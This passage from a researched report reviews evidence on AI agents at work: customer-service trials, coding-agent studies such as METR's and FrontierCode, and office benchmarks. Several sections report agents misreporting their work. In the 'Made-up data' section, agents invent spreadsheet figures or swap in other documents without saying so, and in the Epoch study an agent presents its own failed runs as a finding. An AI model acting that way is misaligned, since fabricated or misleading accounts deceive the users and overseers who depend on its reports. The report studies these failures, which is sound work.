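Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to attention. With the agent doing part of the work, workers switched away from their other chats slightly less often. But they spent only 6 fewer seconds per chat away from the customer, compared with an average of 213 seconds. In the chats that Ni and colleagues studied, a reduction of that size was associated with a rating only about 0.006 points higher. The two groups of workers differ and that relationship may not be causal, but it suggests that time away accounts for little of the 0.091-point gain. Workers may have had more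 energy for their other chats, or may have favoured them because they carried the quality bonus. The gain may also be smaller, since it was 0.058 points in the hourly analysis.

The balance would change if the agent took on more work. Let s be the share of chats that go to the agent. If both effects on ratings stayed the same, the gain and the loss would cancel out when

s × 0.412 = (1 − s) × 0.091,

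which gives s = 0.18. Above about 18% of chats, average ratings would fall. The effects would probably not stay the same, because workers with fewer chats of their own could give each one more attention, but a pilot on 5.8% of chats is a poor guide to what would happen at 50%.

When AI takes over routine work, the remaining work can also become harder. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment with 40 workers and 3,144 customers in which an AI chatbot screened out people who weren't interested. Skilled workers benefited most. Less skilled workers became slower because the customers who reached them were the difficult ones. Alibaba's trial could not detect this kind of effect in the workers' other chats because treated and control workers received the same mix of those chats.

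### Why the two trials do not show that assistants beat agents

Ratings rose with the assistant and fell with the agent. The trials differed in much more than the system, so these results don't establish that Alibaba should have kept the assistant.

| | Assistant trial | Agent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–February 2024 | August 2024 |
| Workers | 5,940, all in their first year | 647, with about a year's experience on average |
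| Cases | Refunds, exchanges and other problems after a purchase | Standard cases that Alibaba judged suitable for the agent |
| Who writes to the customer | The worker | The agent, until a worker takes over |
| Chat time | −1.1% | −15.5% |
| Rating | +0.042 | −0.412 |
| Repeat contacts | No change within three days | No detectable change within seven days |

Standard cases may be those where a worker with an assistant has least to add, or where customers most expect a quick and correct answer. The assistant's average effect also includes many chats in which workers ignored it, whereas the agent started every chat it received. A fair comparison would randomly divide the same set of standard cases among workers alone, workers with an assistant and supervised agents, and follow all the customers for the same number of days.

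Each trial does support a narrower conclusion about the system it tested. New workers gave slightly better service with the assistant, and customers with standard problems were less satisfied with the agent. Alibaba developed the assistant in 2023 and the agent in 2024, so both ran on models that are now old. A current model would probably need fewer technical escalations, but it is less clear how customers would rate it.

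### Other field experiments with agents

An agent's measured benefit depends heavily on what it replaces. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. In one, an agent answered shoppers' questions before they bought anything, and sales rose by 16.3%. Shoppers in the control group got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. The experiment therefore shows the value of answering customers at all, but it did not test whether a person would have sold more.

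Another of the seven experiments compared an agent with people. When a customer asks the bank to reverse a card payment, the seller can contest the claim, which takes evidence and a written defence. An agent that did this work raised the success rate by 15%. Here too, the existing effort was limited. Sellers had left more than half of these disputes unanswered, and a few outsourced workers handled cases that sellers neglected. The retailer did not share detailed data for this experiment, and three of the five authors were its employees or consultants at the time.

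In the most recent trial, a company tested its own product. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared the sales agent Javo with human staff on 20 websites between May and September 2026. Among visitors who used the chat, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo and 11.20% of those who talked to a person went on to buy, book or become a sales lead. Javo cost 1.8% as much per conversation as the staff. It matched their results even though it introduced itself as an AI.

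The websites assigned visitors at random, but visitors then chose whether to chat. The agent greeted people after 25 seconds on a product page, while the human staff used each site's usual chat window, so the two may have attracted different customers. The trial also involved sales rather than customer service, so it does not show how the agent would handle a complaint, such as one about a sofa that arrived broken.

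*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares customers' recommendation scores for five support agents in regular use with those for expert workers. Four of the agents scored within about 10 percentage points of the experts. The fifth, which helps people with overdue loans, scored 23.6 points lower. This fits Alibaba's experience with upset customers, but debt cases are also complicated, and the comparison can't show how much each difficulty contributed to the gap.

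None of these studies shows how much of a low rating comes from the agent's work and how much from the customer's dislike of dealing with a machine. *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments*, a trial registered in July 2026, could help separate the two. Students bring 15 scripted problems to human workers and 15 to an AI agent, without knowing which is which, so a gap in ratings would have to come from the service itself. However, people with a scripted problem may be more patient than people who are waiting for their own money.

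## What does the evidence from software development show?

A coding agent can run the program it has just changed and check that it works, whereas a customer service agent often can't tell whether it has solved the customer's problem. Most software projects have automated tests, small programs that run part of the software and report an error if the result is wrong. An agent can run hundreds of these tests in minutes, fix what fails and run the tests again.

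This quick feedback is one reason delegation has gone furthest in programming. The work is also entirely digital, so an agent can read and edit the same files as a programmer. Most changes are easy to undo because programmers use version control, software that records every change and can restore an earlier state. However, version control can't restore customer data that a faulty program has deleted.

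AI first became common in programming as code completion, which suggests the next lines while a programmer types. Coding agents do much more of the job, finding faults, editing files, running tests and revising their own work, as Alenezi (2026) describes in *From Determinism to Delegation*. Studies of code completion provide little evidence about agents, because a programmer using completion still decides on every line.

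### From request to merge

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a small job for a coding agent. An open-source program prints warnings from many places in its code. The maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, wants one new function to print them all, so that each starts with "warning:" and goes to the channel for error messages.

1. **Request.** The maintainer describes the change. With Google's Gemini CLI, according to TechTarget, it is enough to mention the agent in a comment on GitHub and tell it what to do. The agent also reads the project's guidelines, which here require new tests and a particular code format.
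2. **Plan.** The agent searches the code for every place that prints a warning.
3. **Edits.** It writes the function and replaces each old warning with a call to it.
4. **Tests.** It adds tests for the new function, runs them along with the existing ones, and corrects whatever fails.
5. **Review.** It opens a pull request, a proposal that shows every changed line. The maintainer accepts it, asks for changes or rejects it.
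6. **Merge.** If the maintainer accepts, the change becomes part of the project's main code.

Planning is harder when the request describes a symptom. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a program that crashed with a memory error. The company's agent, CodeMender, traced the crash to a different part of the program, which tracked XML elements incorrectly, and the final patch changed only a few lines. In the commercial version, other language models check each patch before a developer reviews and applies it, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*.

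Claude Opus 4.8, one of the best models available in mid-2026, consistently failed the warning task at the review stage. When a warning was several lines long, the model printed the first line with the new function and the rest with the old command. The user sees the same text, so a test of the program's behaviour would pass. But if someone later changed the function to save warnings to a file, only the first line of each would be saved. Under the maintainer's criteria, this is a reason to refuse the change.

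### From a slowdown to a probable speed-up

Between February and June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial that is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists on large open-source projects. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for that task. They could choose their own tools, so the trial measured a mixture of code completion, chat and early agents.

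Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but Dubach (2026) notes that the developers believed it had made them 20% faster. This gap is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of the time they save.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered more than 800 tasks.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
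|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial did not establish a speed-up. METR still thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than the table shows, because people had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part, between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

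Holding back a few tasks from a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.75 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of nearly half. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the measured saving is 5%. METR believes that the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but agents are likely to help most in those cases.

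Agents also made it harder to measure how long tasks took. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some didn't know how many hours to record for each task. Some also told METR that the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so the same number of hours may not have produced work of the same quality.

TFD (2026), an outside analyst, looked for larger gains in METR's data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster. These gains are modest compared with the speed-ups some participants reported, but the analysis can't include tasks that nobody submitted.

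Alenezi contrasts METR's early finding of a slowdown with field experiments that found double-digit productivity gains. These results can all be right, because the developers METR studied already knew their projects well, and a tool helps them less than it would help someone new to the code.

Neither trial covers the models of late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, point out that the abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments that give everyone the same tasks. Until someone runs one, the best reading of the trials is that early-2025 tools slowed down at least some experts and late-2025 tools probably sped them up, but nobody has a reliable figure for current agents.

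### Would a maintainer merge it?

The warning task comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. FrontierCode checks whether a project's maintainer would merge the code, while older benchmarks mostly check whether the code works. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed them. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check the program's behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. Other checks test whether the agent changed files it should have left alone. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, because a test that passes before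 the repair is not evidence that the repair worked.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing every instance of a bug when the request mentions only one.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
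| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The models scored within about 10 points of each other on the older version, but the gap on the new one is almost 28 points. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1% (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026).

That does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes. The average score is

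share of solutions that pass × average score of those that pass.

If passing solutions score 80% on average, a result of 49.1% means that about 61% of solutions pass. The pass rate would be as low as 49.1% only if every passing solution scored 100%.

FrontierCode may also be stricter than the projects themselves. Cognition audits the benchmark's reference answers, and in 80% of the tasks the final answer differs from the change that the project merged. Some audits found subtle faults in the merged code, and one found a security hole. Some code that people wrote and maintainers accepted might therefore fail the benchmark too. Scores for human programmers on the same tasks would show how much of the remaining 51% is due to the agents.

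The benchmark also grades a finished submission, whereas a maintainer can ask for a correction. Fixing the fault in the warning task would take one comment and perhaps a minute of the agent's time. An agent that fails half the tasks at the first attempt can therefore still be useful if someone notices what is wrong. Lu and colleagues said in June that they had no plans to publish the tasks, because models could then learn the answers. This keeps the test fair but prevents outsiders from judging whether the blockers are reasonable.

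### What happens to agents' changes on GitHub

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 33,000 pull requests written by agents. The median review took 3.92 hours for changes related to security and 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for the rest. Reviewers more often rejected complex changes and those with long titles, and these features predicted rejection better than the mention of security did.

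The median review time of seven minutes may mean that most of the changes were trivial, since that is enough time to read a few lines but hardly enough to understand a large change. It may also mean that people approved code without reading it closely, or that the person who requested a change also merged it, as often happens in small projects. Review time alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

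Counts of accepted changes are also hard to interpret. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that open-source projects had accepted 72 security fixes from its CodeMender agent in six months. This shows that the agent could produce fixes good enough for other people's projects. Calculating a success rate would also require knowing how many fixes the agent attempted, how many its developers discarded before submission, and how many the projects rejected.

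Even a true acceptance rate would only describe changes at the time they were merged. The warning function would have worked that day and caused trouble when somebody next edited it. A fair measure of rework would follow agents' changes for several months and count how many were reversed or rewritten. It would also need the same count for human changes of similar size in the same projects, because programmers constantly rewrite each other's code too.

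### How AI companies use coding agents

The most striking figures come from the companies that build the models. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the results. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares this with a survey by the company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Neither percentage measures delegation. "Significantly assisted" code can include a function that a programmer wrote with code completion as well as one that an agent wrote alone.

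According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both can be true because an engineer can redirect an agent several times without writing any code. The remaining 12% or so is a better estimate of how much the laboratory had fully delegated than the share of code written by AI. It is still imperfect, because the 88% includes both changes that needed one short correction and changes that took an afternoon of joint work, and changes that need no help are probably smaller on average than those that do.

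Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that, working without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Results vary this widely even within one company's technical work, so "coding" is too broad for a single success rate.

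### More code and more finished work

Engineers at Anthropic ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They probably do not finish eight times as much work, because agents may write longer code for the same result, and they make it worthwhile to build small tools that nobody would have bothered with before.

Writing code is also only part of the job. Dubach puts it at 25% to 35% of the time that goes into software, with the rest going to work such as design, review and maintenance. If coding takes a share p of the time and AI makes it s times as fast, the whole job becomes

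1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With p = 0.3 and s = 8, the result is 1.36, so coding eight times as fast gets the whole job done only 36% faster. If coding took no time at all, the figure would rise only to 1.43. Agents also test and debug, though, so they may speed up a larger part of the job. If they did 60% of it eight times as fast, the total would be about 2.1 times as fast.

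The formula assumes that the other work stays the same, but more code usually means more to review. An engineer who used to spend 4 hours a week reading colleagues' changes would need 32 hours to read eight times as many with equal care. A company can let reviews take up most of the week, accept quicker reviews, or have software do some of the reviewing.

People who use the tools report a similar gap. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from a factor of 1.4 to 2. Respondents also thought that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value, but the survey's current estimates may also be too high.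 METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, similarly concludes that AI research and development had not significantly accelerated end to end, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. This was the case even though AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code.

About seven weeks later, the head of the laboratory sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. Agents may have begun to make a difference by then. But a laboratory can release models more often without improving them faster, and an interview is weaker evidence than a detailed assessment.

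### Work that has no automatic tests

FrontierCode suggests that the results from coding will carry over only partly. Models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, as Cognition observes, but they struggle with what the user leaves unsaid. One task in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, asks for part of a program to be made at least 5,000 times as fast and describes the tests that will check this. Office requests, such as asking a colleague for a market summary, are rarely that detailed. The warning task was closer to ordinary office work, because the code did everything the request said and still fell short of what the maintainer wanted.

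Coding agents may look better than agents in other fields for two reasons. Tests help the agent correct mistakes as it works, and they help people find the remaining mistakes afterwards. By contrast, if an agent's briefing for a manager leaves out the most important fact, no test reports an error, and the manager may not know enough to notice the omission.

Agents can fall short even when they have a measurable goal. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a method for training AI models. The agents could run experiments to measure how well their ideas worked, and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best method achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had got from a method the models had never seen. Experiments can show that an idea has failed, but the agent still has to think of a better one, and each attempt in this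 kind of research is far slower and more expensive than running a set of software tests.

Some office tasks resemble coding. An agent that enters invoices can check that the lines add up to the total and that the supplier exists, and a worker can correct a wrong entry before any money moves. An organisation can add such checks itself, much as the team with the Spark agent put automated tests between the sandbox and the live system. These checks would catch a wrong total, but not a correct-looking invoice for goods that never arrived.

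## How well do agents complete workplace tasks in tests?

Most office work has no equivalent of a software project's automated tests, so researchers measuring agents on it have to write the tasks and decide what counts as a good result. Their choices greatly affect the scores. In 2026, the best agents scored above 80% on one test of professional work and below 16% on another.

### How a workplace test is made

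A workplace test, or benchmark, combines a request, the material needed to carry it out, and a way to grade the result. *OfficeTown* (2026) has 406 tasks from 23 simulated organisations. In one task, the agent gets the measurements of a part and some engineering references, and has to produce a workbook with its own calculations that compares two ways of clamping the part. The grader has a rubric, a list of what a good result must contain, which the agent doesn't get. For this task, the rubric covers whether the design is mechanically plausible and whether the workbook agrees with the code. The average task has about 12 criteria.

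The tasks usually come from people who do the work. The professionals who supplied GDPval's tasks averaged 14 years' experience, according to Patwardhan and colleagues. For the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a test of freelance work, 358 freelancers supplied projects with the original brief, the input files, and the work they had delivered. The test's makers kept 240 of 550 projects after checking that they were complete and of professional quality, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

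Other researchers test agents in simulated workplaces. *ShellBench* (2026) describes TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company, and AutomationBench, which simulates 47 office applications containing deliberately misleading records.

Xu and colleagues note that the grader can be a program, a person or a language model. A program can check exactly whether a record has the right value, but not whether a report is persuasive. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) therefore uses both a program and a language model to grade each of its 50 office tasks. Before releasing the test, its makers ran the grader on saved answers to make sure it didn't penalise good work.

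A model can badly misjudge the quality of agents' work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) describes an attempt to replace the RLI's human graders with a model. The researchers adjusted the model judge until it accepted about as much work from older agents as people did, then gave it work from two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. Grading a 3D design properly requires opening and inspecting it in professional software, which agents still do poorly.

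The RLI therefore relies on a majority vote of three people, and Scale AI reports that its graders agree 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because graders reject nearly all the work. Two graders who each accepted one project in 40 at random would agree about 95% of the time.

### One task, from request to grade

In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 150 customer support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. People with customer support experience wrote the tasks.

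One request is to find the support tickets filed under "other" that belong under "returns". The agent gets the request, a description of its role, and tools for searching the shop's records. It can make any number of tool calls.

OpenAI's GPT-5 found all the relevant tickets but left one off its list. In that ticket, a customer wants a refund because their son used their card without permission, and mentions that the package arrived a few hours ago. A refund request could mean a return or a cancelled order, but Ritchie and colleagues reason that this one must be a return because the package has arrived.

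A language model then compares the agent's answer with the expert's rubric. The answer is incomplete, so the agent fails the task, even though it chose the right tools and retrieved the right data.

Ritchie and colleagues regard the ticket as unambiguous, but the customer never offers to return anything. A careful worker might have filed it as a payment dispute or asked for clarification. A model that disagrees with the expert in such cases loses the point even if the expert is wrong.

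The best model in December 2025, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. Weaker models often failed earlier in the process. Several searched for graphics cards by "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database listed the name without a space, and told the customer that the shop didn't carry them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried a different search. All these models are now about a year old or older, and simple search errors like this were already rare in the strongest of them.

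### People and agents on the same sixteen tasks

Most tests grade only the result. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (October 2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford also recorded the steps people and agents took. They hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data, predicting share prices and designing a company's web page. They gave the same tasks to ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source agent OpenHands. Programs graded the work at several checkpoints.

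The agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed successfully. The paper's introduction describes the agents as 88.3% to 96.6% faster, but the 96.6% figure is the reduction in the number of actions, not in time. The number of actions is a poor basis for comparison because typing a short phrase could count as one action for a person, and writing a whole file could count as one action for an agent.

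The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with the other, or 96.2% and 90.4% less. However, the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, and these costs don't include checking or repairs. If half of the more expensive agent's results fail and a freelancer redoes them, the average cost rises to $2.39 + 0.5 × $24.79, or about $14.79. The saving then disappears if checking costs more than $10 a task.

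People and agents went through much the same stages, with 83% of their steps matching, but used different tools. Agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even for visual work such as slides and logos. People mostly worked in ordinary applications, where they could see the result as they worked. People also did things nobody had asked for. Two of the three freelancers who designed the web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while every agent's version worked only on laptops.

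The freelancers could use any software, including AI. Those who used AI to augment their work, for example by asking a chatbot for logo ideas, were 24.3% faster than those who didn't use AI. The 17.7% slowdown mentioned earlier occurred among those who used AI to automate a whole task.

The second figure comes from very few people. About a quarter of the 48 recorded sessions involved AI, and in three-quarters of those the freelancers used it only to augment their own work, which leaves about three sessions of full automation. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and those who automated tended to know less about the task, so they might have been slower even without it.

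Dividing a task between a person and an agent could work better. Manus failed one data analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. When a person collected the files first, it completed the analysis correctly and 68.7% faster than the person working alone. In this demonstration, the researchers already knew why Manus had failed, which a manager would first have to find out.

### Made-up data

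Some of the agents' failures looked like successes. One task was to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which is easy for a person. An agent that couldn't read the images made up plausible numbers and delivered them in an Excel file without mentioning the problem. In another task, an agent had trouble reading the annual reports the user had supplied, so it used reports it found on the web instead. That may do little harm when the reports are public, but with a company's private files the agent could end up analysing the wrong documents.

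A supervisor who reads a summary of the agent's steps may not notice that the agent invented data. The researchers used a language model to summarise each recording, and found that the summaries often just repeated the user's instruction. One summary described a program that extracted data from five receipts, but the agent had invented all five entries. Someone would have to compare the spreadsheet with the receipts to find the fabrication.

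The researchers suspect that training encourages this behaviour when it rewards an agent for producing a file regardless of its contents. Better guidance sometimes helped. When they gave the agent a description of how a person had handled the bills, it read them one at a time and completed the task correctly.

Newer models still do similar things. In one RLI project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, untextured 3D model that looked nothing like the picture.

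Some evidence suggests improvement since then. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model made misleading claims about its own capabilities at a rate of 4.2% in an internal test, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such claims are a narrower problem than inventing the contents of a spreadsheet, and OpenAI was testing its own product.

### Scores at launch and in 2026

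Scores on most workplace tests have risen quickly, so a test's launch score says little about current agents.

| Test | Work | Best score at launch | Later best score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | 47% (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | About 74% (updated results, before the models of late 2026) | Comparisons in which the model's work beat or tied with a professional's |
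| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, including design, video and data analysis | 2.5% (Manus, late 2025) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) | Projects that a reasonable client would accept |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and legal tasks | 24.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, January 2026) | 49.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2026); 82.4% (Gemini 4 Argon, late 2026), perhaps on a different measure | For the first two scores, tasks that met every criterion on one attempt |

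CoinGeek reported that GDPval's launch score comes from 220 tasks. Newer models also seem to work more efficiently on these tasks. In runs by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Both are well above ten steps, the point at which most teams surveyed by Pan and colleagues had a person step in.

Better models explain only part of the RLI's increase from 2.5% to 15.8%, because the agents also got larger budgets and feedback on their work. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 per project. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, counting failed attempts, while the freelancers charged $633 on average. Most runs stayed under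 the limit, so the actual cost was lower, but a low success rate can still offset much of an agent's price advantage.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) reported the 24.0% figure, and Mercor, the company behind the test, reported the 49.6% figure on the same measure. The 82.4% figure comes from Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. The increase from 24.0% to 82.4% may partly reflect a change of measure or tasks, because Mercor publishes both an average score and the share of tasks that meet every criterion, and it revised the test in September 2026.

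AutomationBench tests agents on office workflows that run across several applications. In OpenAI's September comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Their predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had scored 18.1% and 17.4%.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The kind of work probably matters more than its length, and the RLI includes a great deal of 3D design, video and audio. Its projects are also longer than GDPval's tasks. The median RLI project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and the average one 28.9, while a GDPval task takes an expert about seven. But within the RLI, agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones. The Center for AI Safety points out that current models fail at transcribing music, which can be quick for a professional, but finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. When Scale AI analysed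 the failures at launch, 45.6% involved poor quality and 35.7% incomplete work, such as a video that broke off early.

Agents also score lower when they have to find the facts and decide which to believe than when the request includes everything they need. AutomationBench deliberately includes misleading records to test this. For example, a customer's file might contain both an old address and the current one, and an agent that writes to the old address fails even if the letter is excellent. Mercor's September revision of APEX-Agents added messier communications for a similar reason. According to Mercor (2026), models sometimes made sense of these messages and sometimes didn't look for the information at all.

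The standard of acceptance can change a score just as much. Suppose every task has ten criteria and an agent meets eight of them each time. Its average score is 80%, but it has not completed a single task. Small error rates add up too. If an agent meets each criterion 95% of the time, and a task has 12 criteria that it passes or fails independently, it meets all of them in only

0.95¹² ≈ 54%

of tasks. In practice an agent's errors tend to occur together, so the true share would probably be higher, but it would still be well below 95%.

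The research group Epoch AI found this difference when it tested agents on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Yet Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

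Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that work. The 65% average therefore excludes a task that Epoch delegated successfully. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the average could stay at 65% while agents take over more of the organisation's work.

### What the tests leave out

Few tests include the complications of a real office, such as a client who changes her mind halfway through or a colleague who knows that the figures in the shared folder are out of date. The RLI excludes projects that need direct contact with a client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents and found their tasks well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but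 they argue that even high scores would not mean that agents could do a whole job.

Tests often leave out organisational rules too. *ShellBench* compares seven sets of professional tasks, and only AutomationBench has a safety component. An agent could therefore score well on the other six even if it read files it should not have opened, as long as the finished document was good.

The gap is widest in the public sector, where the law may require an authority to document how it reached a decision and to treat people equally. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) searched about 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks for tests that follow a whole process of linked tasks, use realistic material, cover work specific to the public sector, and report both cost and fairness. No test met all the criteria. Only 20.7% of the papers reported cost and 1.9%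 reported fairness.

Testing the whole process matters because a decision depends on the work before and after it. Rystrøm and colleagues mention two failures of automated government, the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS system, which reviewers have partly blamed on too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps around it. A test in which an agent receives a complete, correct case file and makes a decision would repeat that mistake.

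An average can also hide unfair treatment of a smaller group, such as applicants who write in a second language. If an agent handles 95% of cases correctly for nine-tenths of applicants but only 60% for the remaining tenth, its overall score is still 91.5%.

The language model that Rystrøm and colleagues used to sort the papers made mistakes. In a sample that people also labelled, the model labelled 15% of papers as public-sector work, while people labelled 24% that way, so the study may have missed some relevant tests. The main conclusion probably still holds, because only one paper reported both cost and fairness, and the model's labels for cost matched people's completely.

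Defenders of benchmarks can argue that a test doesn't have to reproduce an office to be useful for comparing systems. Giving two agents the same request and the same files makes the comparison fair, which is rarely possible in a workplace, where one team may have easier cases or better data. Even a flawed grader can be good enough for ranking systems. The RLI's model judge greatly overestimated how much of the new models' work people would accept, but it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

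However, tests do not always compare models under equal conditions. The RLI runs each company's models in that company's own scaffold, and it gave Fable 5 three times the budget of the others because the model costs more to run. Small differences in score also mean little. In Mercor's newsletter, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is two points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but each score has a margin of error of almost five points. Rankings can also change with the kind of work. Gemini 4 Argon leads Mercor's list but was well behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode.

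An organisation buying an agent can therefore use public tests to draw up a shortlist, but not to predict how much of its own work an agent will complete. Epoch's approach is better suited to making that prediction. The organisation can take a few dozen tasks its workers have already finished, give the agent only what the workers had at the start, and grade the results as it would grade an employee's. The tasks can include messy cases, such as one where the client changed the request halfway through.

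## Why can an agent with a good average score still be unreliable?

An average score is the share of attempts that succeed. Two agents with the same average can differ in how consistently they succeed when repeating a task, how well they handle a request when a customer words it differently, how well they identify their own wrong answers, and how much damage their failures do.

### Two agents that both average 80%

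Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, each time it tries. Agent B always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. One attempt at each task gives both a score of about 80%, so researchers repeat the tasks and calculate two other figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For agent A and four attempts,

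pass@4 = 1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 99.8%

pass^4 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

B scores 80% on both, because trying again never changes its result.

A and B are the two extremes. If attempts are independent, any agent that averages 80% has a pass^4 between 41% and 80%. For an agent that averages 99%, the range is 96% to 99%, so the difference between agents like A and B matters less as the average approaches 100%.

B is easier to deploy if people can recognise in advance which tasks it will fail. Suppose it handles every refund correctly except those involving gift cards. The shop's software can then send gift-card refunds to a worker and leave the rest to B. No such rule works for A, because any refund could be one of the 20% it fails. A may also give different answers to two customers with identical problems.

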